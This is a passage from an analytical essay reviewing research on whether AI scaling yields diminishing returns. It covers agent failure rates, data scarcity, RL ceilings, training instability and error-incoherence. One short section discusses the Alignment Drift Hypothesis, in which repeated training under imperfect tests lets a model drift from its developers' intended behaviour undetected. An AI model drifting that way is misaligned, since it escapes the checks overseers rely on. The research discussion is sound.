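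In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. New analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k for how the failure rate changes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. As models improved, they failed less often at every point in a task, but k hardly changed.

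With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. High reliability also looks much further away than under a constant rate. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about six seconds instead of 104. Ord treats these figures as deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that this evidence can't show that the failure rate falls during a task. A success curve that compares different tasks mixes changes during a task with differences between tasks. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose individual k is any value from 0.6 up, including values above 1, which mean that failure becomes more likely as the task goes on.

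Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these possibilities. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance of completing a one-hour task twice in a row should equal the chance of completing a two-hour task once. If the rate rises during a task, two short successes are more likely than one long one, and if it falls, they are less likely. The comparison still works when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

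Zhao applied it to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, comparisons between runs started at different times suggested a rising rate for all five frontier models. In the newer release, only five frontier models could be compared this way, and three showed a rise. When Zhao kept only tasks with directly measured human times, no frontier model showed a rise.

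The case for rising failure rates is therefore weak, and it depends on untested assumptions about the tasks and runs. Zhao, the preprint's only author, acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked it. Even if failure rates do rise, that wouldn't prove that mistakes compound, because tasks might get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Finding out whether mistakes compound requires experiments that vary the length of the same task, as researchers have begun to do for long-horizon execution.

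### A ceiling that comes from the task

Majumdar's reliability ceiling concerns a different source of error, the part of the right answer that the prompt leaves undetermined. He defines the ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

where X is the prompt and Y is the right output. H(Y), the entropy, measures how uncertain the output is before anyone has seen the prompt. I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes.

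Suppose there are eight equally likely outputs. Identifying the right one takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits. If the prompt narrows the eight to two, it removes 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is 2/3. The best possible model can then only guess between those two, and it will be right half the time. Its success rate differs from the 2/3 ceiling because R* is a share of information.

The proof is that a model given only the prompt can't output more information about the right answer than the prompt contains.

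Majumdar splits the missing information into a "resolvable" part and a subjective part. In the example, the last bit might be in a client's file, and a developer can then close the gap by giving the model the file. Or the choice might depend on the reader's taste and have no fixed answer, in which case no amount of context will close the gap.

For arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification, the prompt determines what counts as correct, so R* is 1 and the theorem sets no limit on what scaling can achieve. Scaling may still fail on these tasks because, as Majumdar acknowledges, an answer can be fully determined and still be too hard to compute. A large number has only one set of prime factors, for example, but finding them may be impractical. The ceiling is therefore a poor explanation for failures on tasks like METR's, which computers can check, and a better one for the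 stalled scores on writing benchmarks.

### How errors spread through an output

Majumdar also models how far a system falls below its ceiling as it writes one token at a time. An output is acceptable if its distance from the right one stays within some tolerance. If each new token has at least a probability ε of exceeding that tolerance by itself, the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). With ε at 0.01, this upper bound falls to 50% after 69 tokens, as in the chain model.

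This result doesn't require independent steps, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so it can't be evidence that models fail to recover. It also assumes that ε has a fixed minimum, but better models might keep lowering ε on tasks that the prompt fully determines.

Smaller errors use up part of the tolerance and make a later failure more likely, even though they don't ruin the output immediately. How far the damage spreads depends on how closely the parts of the output are related. Majumdar measures this with a "dependency kernel", a table of how much each token reveals about every other token when the prompt and the rest of the output are known.

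He argues that in code, the strongest relations are between nearby tokens, such as matching brackets. An error there raises the risk for only a limited stretch of later tokens, so the extra damage per token stays below a fixed bound. In a poem, rhyme, tone and imagery connect distant lines, so an early error raises the risk at every later position. For this reason alone, the chance of an acceptable poem falls at least exponentially with length.

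The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because his bound for code also permits an exponential fall and limits only how severe it can be. Whether poems deteriorate faster than code depends on constants he doesn't measure. His illustration covers only 32 tokens at a time from five datasets, but a real program can fail because of a function thousands of lines away.

### What a checker changes

In Majumdar's model, a perfect verifier inspects the output at intervals and replaces any faulty part before the model continues, so an error can raise the risk only until the next inspection. This suits code, where a program can check syntax or run tests on unfinished work, but not a poem, because nobody can fully judge an opening line before the ending exists.

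In the chain model, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If a perfect checker tests each block of ten steps, the agent can redo any block that fails. About 90% of blocks succeed the first time, so the agent finishes the whole task after about 1,106 steps on average, 11% more than if it made no errors.

How often the agent succeeds depends heavily on the quality of the checker. If the checker misses one faulty block in 20, the agent delivers a correct result only 59% of the time. Redoing a block helps only if the agent can get it right on another attempt. Error-incoherence therefore matters, because repeated attempts can remove inconsistent errors but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

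### Proofs that some errors are unavoidable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists five limits that scaling can't remove: hallucination, poor use of long contexts, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval of documents, and poor alignment between text and images. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

The formal proofs are mostly about hallucination. One of them lists every possible model and every possible input, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. But because the answers are chosen to make the models wrong, the proof doesn't show that they must fail on any question people care about. The paper also claims that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but its printed construction again pairs each model with only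 one. Pairing each model with infinitely many inputs would repair the proof.

Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it in every case, so any language model must get infinitely many cases wrong. This limit applies equally to every other computer program, and the proof gives no estimate of how often a model will fail in ordinary work. Majumdar makes the same criticism of such existence proofs.

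A result about arbitrary facts is closer to everyday use. A model can't deduce a stranger's birthday from a general pattern, so it has to memorise each one, and the training data it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. A model that can look up birthdays doesn't face this limit in the same form.

For long contexts, the paper combines proofs under simplifying assumptions with measurements by other researchers. In one of these measurements, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters effectively used only about 64,000 tokens of a 128,000-token window. The paper traces weak reasoning to training that rewards likely text, fragile retrieval to limited space for documents, and trouble with images to training dominated by language. These explanations concern how developers build and train current systems, so they may not apply to systems built or trained differently.

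### Drift over repeated training

Errors can build up over successive rounds of training through what *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes as "model collapse", in which a new model learns an earlier model's factual errors as fact. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a broader idea, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned system, one that behaves as its developers intend, drifts from that behaviour when it is repeatedly modified under imperfect measures.

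Suppose each round of training moves a model's behaviour one unit away from what the developers want, always in the same direction. If their tests let them remove 20% of the total deviation each round, the deviation levels off at five units. If the tests can't detect it, it reaches 50 units after 50 rounds. If the undetected changes were in random directions instead, they would partly cancel, and the typical deviation after 50 rounds would be about seven units.

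On this arithmetic, drift is most dangerous when the same blind spot affects every round. Developers can limit it by testing the model in independent ways or by going back to an earlier version. Because the calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, drift would reduce the returns to scaling only if larger models went through more rounds of modification, or if their deviations were larger or harder to detect.

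## Training experiments: what more compute buys and whether large runs stay stable

Scaling laws and chain models both rest on assumptions that researchers can test by varying compute and keeping everything else the same. These studies need dozens or hundreds of training runs, so nearly all of them use models far smaller than those at the frontier. Applying their findings to frontier models therefore requires a long extrapolation.

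### How soon text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the tokens, so demand for text doubles every year.

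*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites only the early end of that range.

Model design affects the date too. Many frontier models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from spring 2025, points out that these sparse models save compute but need more text. A model that uses one parameter in 32 does best with about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a model that uses them all. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model, so the essay estimates 240 for the sparse model. At that ratio, a training run of 4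 × 10²⁷ FLOP would do best with about 400 trillion tokens.

Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, whose developers disclosed the size of their training sets, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens respectively. The 400 trillion figure is rough because it assumes that two ratios from separate studies can be multiplied together. A developer could also choose a less sparse model and use more compute.

### Training on the same text again

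The simplest remedy is to go through the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes were close to lossless, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their result. They replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count:

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 41 passes are worth about 15, and more passes can never bring the total above 16.

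In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real models do get worse if they see the same text too often, because they start memorising it. Kim and colleagues note that the earlier team had left out most of the runs in which this happened. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm back in. They count every repeated token as useful, then add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

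P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant that they fit to the data. Doubling both the model size and the number of extra passes quadruples the penalty. Their more detailed version fits better, and in it the harm grows faster than in proportion to the number of passes.

They then tested their formula against the Chinchilla formula by training two models, each with 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same 500 million unique tokens. The Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model's loss was about 0.14 lower. A developer who used the Chinchilla formula here would have wasted part of the compute budget and might have attributed the higher loss to a limit of scaling.

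### How far better methods stretch the data

Kim and colleagues asked what a developer could achieve with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, restored the gains. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models tested was about 30 times the usual one. Ensembling means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions.

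| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Equivalent increase in data, extrapolated | Equivalent increase in data, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models, usual settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The extrapolated figures for the improved recipes assume infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them. The measured figures come from a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five such models. An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but the team trained one small model on the output of an eight-model ensemble and kept 83% of the benefit.

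The gain is real but small for the amount of compute used. Training the five models takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the 16 passes that the team's tuning rule implies. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens would be used to train a model with 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The ensemble therefore used roughly 10,000 times as much compute for a benefit equivalent to 3.75 times the data. A developer with plenty of text would have used that much compute to train on 100 times the data.

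If demand for text doubles every year, a factor of 3.75 covers a little less than two years of growth and a factor of 5.17 a little more than two. These estimates hold only if the factors stay the same at frontier scale. Kim and colleagues expect them to, because their fitted curves for the different recipes have similar slopes, but their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, and Qwen 3's was more than 20,000 times larger.

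The earlier curve from Lovelace and colleagues saturated because of their training recipe, which Baron and colleagues later improved. The older recipe keeps weight decay and other settings fixed at every scale. Baron and colleagues found that, with 100 million tokens of data, it reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and that more compute made the predicted loss worse. They tuned the settings at 110 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of passes over it, fitted formulas for how the best settings change, and added ensembling. With these changes, loss kept falling, to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰.

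Masking some of the input gives a smaller gain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. They also re-examined reports that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens, do better than ordinary models when text is scarce. At standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, so most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion models with poorly tuned ordinary ones.

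Xu and colleagues also found a deeper problem with the Chinchilla formula. Because it adds separate terms for model size and data, it predicts that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In their experiments, the large model's loss rose more. The compute requirements derived from the formula therefore don't apply once developers start repeating their data.

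### The case that repetition fails at scale

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are less hopeful about large models. They estimated how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one, and let this value vary with the size of the model and how much data it had. Repeated and paraphrased tokens were both worth less when the model was larger or had more data.

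Their fitted formula implies a limit on how much repeating the training text can help, however often it is repeated. At 20 tokens per parameter, repetition is worth at most about four extra datasets for a model with 600 million parameters, about one and a half for 7 billion, and about half of one for 70 billion. The runs took more than 250,000 hours on H100 chips but went no higher than 600 million parameters, so the figures for the two larger sizes are extrapolations.

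A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* had already raised a similar doubt about repeating training data. The evidence that repetition helps came from datasets below a trillion tokens, and the reader thought a much larger dataset might already contain so many versions of the same ideas that training on it again would add little. The author replied that ordinary scaling laws already include the falling value of additional text, and that new text at least keeps the slow improvement going.

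Qin and Kim may disagree partly because they used different settings. Qin and colleagues tried weight decay only up to 1.6 and did not use ensembles, whereas Kim's largest models did best with weight decay of 3.2. Larger models memorise more readily, so weight decay that is too weak harms them most, which would make repeating data look worse at scale than it has to be. Settling this would require carefully tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters, and nobody has published such an experiment.

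### Text written by other models

Another remedy is to have a model write more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started from the same 200 million tokens and used Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to rewrite each document as an encyclopedia article. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites, and tested it on ordinary web text. With 32 rewrites per document, its loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much data, but the loss had levelled off by that point.

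The gain depended on how the synthetic text was arranged. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadocument" raised it to 1.64 times. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off.

The model writing the text was much larger than the student and had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of its knowledge may have leaked into the rewrites. The team gives reasons to think that this doesn't fully explain the figures, but a frontier developer has no larger model to write its training text.

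An experiment in the 2025 paper avoids the problem. The team trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The second model did better than the first. Model collapse is therefore not inevitable, at least for one round of training on generated text with real text in the mixture.

Qin and colleagues got a worse result from paraphrasing. They extrapolate that it stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. But their paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may reflect that model's weakness. In both their results and Kim's, the benefit for a given generator and method levels off as the number of rewrites grows.

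### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling that recipes can move

RL needs tasks and a way of scoring attempts, not more web text, so it is one place to put compute when text runs short. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied what that compute buys in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Their curve for the success rate on held-out problems is S-shaped:

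S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, S₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 20,000, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 80,000. A recipe that halves M reaches each of these scores with half the compute but never passes 60%. A recipe that raises A to 70% may improve more slowly at first but score higher in the end, so someone relying on a short test can pick the wrong recipe.

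Khatri and colleagues found that details such as how they averaged the loss and in what order they presented problems mostly altered how fast the model improved. The choice of loss function, the numerical precision of one part of the calculation and the use of a larger model altered the ceiling on performance. With a stable training recipe, they could predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part.

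So RL saturates more sharply than pretraining. In the example, each doubling of compute eventually halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, until hardly any improvement is left. But the ceiling applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. A developer can therefore use an S-shaped curve to decide when to change something, but not to predict how high the next recipe's ceiling will be.

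### What RL would have to deliver

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding will stop growing at its recent pace around the end of the decade, at about the time natural text runs out. Progress would then depend heavily on whether RL creates new abilities that apply broadly or mostly elicits abilities already learned in pretraining, in which case the pretrained model limits what RL can do.

The essay's main evidence for a limit is a study from Tsinghua University, *Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@k. Models trained with RL did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

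To see how this can happen, suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, while the RL-trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model solves 60% and the original solves 5%. With 18 attempts per problem, the original solves just over 60%, and with 100 it solves more than 99%. RL has made the model far more reliable on some problems but unable to solve the rest.

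In that study, more RL didn't raise the crossing point and sometimes lowered it. The essay argues that if the original model's performance at the crossing point caps what any amount of RL can achieve, the method's potential is badly limited, because many important tasks remain unsolved even after 400 attempts.

Runs of 150 to 450 training steps are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The essay itself gives a counterexample in the game-playing system AlphaZero, which acquired abilities through RL that it didn't start with. It also notes that pass@k with a large k has little practical use, since outside a test there is often no way to tell which attempt was right. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to near-certainty on 60% of problems would be very valuable to a customer, even if RL only elicited abilities the model already had.

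When the essay appeared, its author could find no public evidence that RL scaled beyond a modest amount of training. Khatri and colleagues have since published some, but they measured average success on problems like those in the training set. Their curves don't show whether the gains carry over to unrelated work, which was the author's larger doubt.

### More compute while the model works

Developers can spend inference compute on longer reasoning, repeated attempts or revision. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared these methods on 15 hard coding tasks. Each method used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and had the same token budget per task.

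The gains from longer reasoning levelled off, as did those from taking the best of many attempts. The second method stopped at 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks) even though the researchers used the real tests to pick the best attempt, because the model never wrote a correct program for the other two tasks.

Performance rose above that level with the methods that showed the model the results of running its program. In the best version, a second instance of the model turned the test results into a list of faults and the first instance revised the program, for up to five rounds. This version solved all 15 tasks in each of three repetitions.

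Li and Shi attribute the difference to the fact that a test result gives the model new information, while extra reasoning and extra attempts draw on the same fixed parameters and prompt. This goes too far as an explanation of why reasoning levels off on code, because a complete specification leaves no information missing, as in Majumdar's analysis. Li and Shi accept that their theorem limits information rather than quality, and that the case for a plateau rests on the experiment.

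The comparison also favored revision with feedback. The same tests guided the revisions and produced the final score, and the model was shown the expected output for each case it failed. Best-of-many selection used those tests only to choose a winner. Customers who ask for new software rarely have a full set of tests, and a model that revises until it passes an incomplete set may leave other faults in place. The two methods' scores also differed by only two tasks.

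In the same paper, results also depended heavily on the checker. A tool that measured the position of every element on a page helped the model remove 40% to 74% of layout faults in figures, slides, web pages and animations. When a model reviewed screenshots instead, the slides got worse. As a judge, it rated 14 of 15 figures perfect, though measurement found only three without faults. A tool that inspected code without running it did not help with bugs that appear only when the program runs.

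Extra inference compute therefore helps most where something outside the model can detect mistakes, as in code and layout. Much office work has no such check, so its returns may be closer to the flat curves for longer reasoning and repeated attempts.

### Why large training runs become unstable

These gains require the training run to finish. The best-known form of instability is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may fade within a few hundred steps or ruin the model. The usual causes are parameter updates that are too large and internal values that grow out of control.

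The training loss of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, spiked about 20 times, according to Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) in *PaLM*. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. When they trained a different saved copy on the skipped batches, the loss did not spike. The spikes therefore came from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the model, not from bad data alone.

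Three years later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. The engineers had found that with Muon, the newer method for adjusting parameters, the scores that attention heads give to earlier tokens tended to grow uncontrollably. They therefore scaled down the parameters responsible whenever a score passed a threshold.

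The Kimi K2 and PaLM training runs used similar amounts of compute. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts that uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM. The comparison shows that engineers learned to prevent spikes at roughly constant compute, but not what happens with a hundred times more, which is about what *Slowdown After 2028* estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

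Muon's history also suggests that a faster training method may bring instability back in a new form, which engineers then have to find and fix. So far, the published cases have ended with a fix, and none shows spikes forcing a developer to give up on a larger model.

### Smooth training can still produce a worse model

A run without spikes may still leave problems that appear only later. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks. They argue that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive, so later changes damage more of what the model has learned.

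More compute made the final product worse here, but the ratio of training tokens to parameters matters more than the amount of compute. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the Chinchilla ratio. The risk is greatest for small models that developers overtrain to save running costs. A developer who put the extra compute into a larger model would face less of this risk.

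Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim in *Stability as a Liability* that stable training itself causes repetitive output. They trained versions of GPT-2 and BERT, two older designs, at 1 to 3 billion parameters and added a controller that held the models' internal statistics steady. Without the controller, common words made up 22% to 28% of the output. Their share was 56% to 68% at a moderate setting and 100% at the strongest, while the training loss still fell smoothly.

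The experiment shows that a model can be useless even when its loss curve is smooth. It is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the collapse happened only when the researchers turned on their own controller, and their larger models were slightly more resistant to it.

The theory behind the claim is also seriously flawed. The standard training objective heavily penalises a model for concentrating on a few of the outputs in its training data, although Meng and colleagues argue that it doesn't. Suppose four outputs are equally common in the data. A model that gives one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each has a loss about 2.1 higher than a model that gives each 25%. Their theorem shows only that a model can end up putting nearly all its probability on the training data as a whole, which is memorisation, not repetition.

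### What frontier laboratories don't publish

The largest runs would test these findings best, but their developers release few details about them. Outsiders can't tell from a finished model how many spikes its developers repaired, how often they restarted, or how much compute they lost on runs they abandoned. If such losses grew with scale, each improvement would take more compute, even if the released models showed no sign of the problem.

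The evidence for RL has an even larger gap. Khatri and colleagues got predictable curves from recipes that stayed stable, on problems whose answers a program can check. Frontier developers also train models on long tasks that involve browsing, writing code and using other software. A single attempt at such a task can run for hours, and the score may reward the wrong thing. No one has published a scaling curve from a controlled study of that kind of training at frontier size.

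## Experiments on whether drift grows with scale

To test whether larger models drift more, researchers have given different models the same tasks and tracked how their behaviour changes as the work gets longer. The studies use similar names for very different measures, which makes their results seem to conflict more than they do.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how capable models fail. A model might do the same wrong thing every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or it might do something different on each attempt. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, put each question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

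error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when the model repeats its mistakes exactly, and 1 when its average answer is right and all of its error is scatter.

Statisticians normally use this formula to compare copies of a model retrained on different data. Here the model stayed fixed, and the scatter came from randomness in how it generates text and, on some tests, from changes to the worked examples in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Two other measures gave similar results.

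The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters, taking at least 30 samples per question. All of these models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests included MMLU, a harder set of science questions called GPQA, repairs to real software from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about attitudes that could make an AI system dangerous.

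On all of these tests, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. For Qwen3 on GPQA, it rose almost identically at every model size, even though the larger models got more answers right.

Models reason longer on hard questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer and shorter halves had similar accuracy, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions than usual.

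The effect of model size was less clear. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Performance improved with model size in every group, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models grew because variance fell faster than bias. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the team calls this trend noisy.

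The rise was clearer in small models that the team trained for the purpose. These models learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, and then had to find that point without help. Larger models got closer, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The smaller models seemed consistent partly because they stopped making progress once they could no longer follow the right path, which reduced the variation between attempts.

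### Why the share can rise while errors fall

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a model is right with probability p. Its average score is p, so its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to an error of 1 − p, which is the failure rate. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. On a set of equally hard questions, error-incoherence therefore equals the success rate and must rise as a model improves.

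| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Squared bias | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 90% |
| Total error after averaging nine attempts | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The larger model makes a fifth as many errors, and both its bias and its variance are lower. Its error-incoherence is higher only because bias has fallen further than variance. The team's score for software repairs works the same way, since each automated test of the code either passes or fails.

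Real question sets mix questions that a model always gets wrong with ones it gets wrong only sometimes. A question it always gets wrong adds only bias, which lowers error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from random variation. Error-incoherence can fall with size on easy questions because a larger model makes far fewer random slips, so consistent mistakes make up more of its remaining error.

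The last row of the table uses the standard result that averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for o4-mini with 320 answers to each GPQA question, averaging up to 32 at a time. In the example, averaging removes four-fifths of the larger model's error and less than half of the smaller model's. High error-incoherence is thus useful to a customer who can cheaply repeat the work and combine the results, but much less useful when an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

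The returns to scaling depend more on total error than on its composition. In the Qwen3 experiments, total error fell as model size increased, even on the questions where error-incoherence may have risen.

### The dispute over what the measure means

Critics objected that this kind of "incoherence" has little to do with incoherent reasoning. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would score 0, while a model that almost never failed could score nearly 100% if its few errors were random. Random behaviour can also be deliberate and sensible, as when a good poker player bluffs at random.

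Critics also thought the paper gave too much weight to cases where larger models looked worse. One pointed to the team's results for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

A member of the team accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of the claims about AI safety went too far. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. In another reply, the team defended the emphasis on scale on the grounds that two of the three kinds of evidence showed that more intelligent systems were less coherent. But those two were the imitation optimisers and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organisations by how intelligent and coherent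 they seemed. The third, the only one that measured real language models of different sizes, gave a mixed result.

A separate criticism is that attempts that happen to run long may end in a wider range of answers than short attempts at the same question, even if the model does not become less stable as it reasons. For example, the question may have two answers that a model can reach by a short plausible argument and two more that take a long one.

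The team's own experiment with reasoning budgets gives this criticism some support. When the researchers told models to reason longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it. Long reasoning may therefore be mostly a sign that a model is having trouble.

Another critic argued that the measure mixes three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction from early in the task, fail to look for information it could easily have found, or have the wrong priorities for the situation. Researchers could test for lost instructions by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and for failures to look for information by giving the agent an explicit way to ask. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of the rise with length but had not run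 these tests.

The distinction is useful, but the last two failures may not be examples of error-incoherence. An agent that never checks for a hazard makes the same mistake every time, which counts as bias.

### Long tasks that need no planning

Error-incoherence doesn't measure how long a model can work before it fails. Measuring that requires tasks that differ only in length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and must keep a running total as the researchers name one word at a time. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total should be 12 after "apple" and −28 after "chair".

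A failure on a real project might come from a bad plan, a missing fact or a slip in carrying out the plan. In this task, only slips can cause failure. The team calls carrying out the plan "execution" and measures it in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct, even if the previous total was wrong.

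The researchers tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, its task accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

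Larger models in both families lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the improvement showed no sign of shrinking with size. The team chose not to fit a scaling law because they had only three or four sizes. The improvement is surprising because the task needs no extra knowledge and the mid-sized models could already do a single step almost perfectly. A benchmark of single steps would have shown hardly any difference between them. Combining several answers from a smaller model didn't produce the same gain.

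### Making more mistakes after a mistake

Turn accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the runs didn't fail at a constant rate. The team considered whether the growing length of the text alone might make models less accurate, or whether past mistakes in that text might make new ones more likely.

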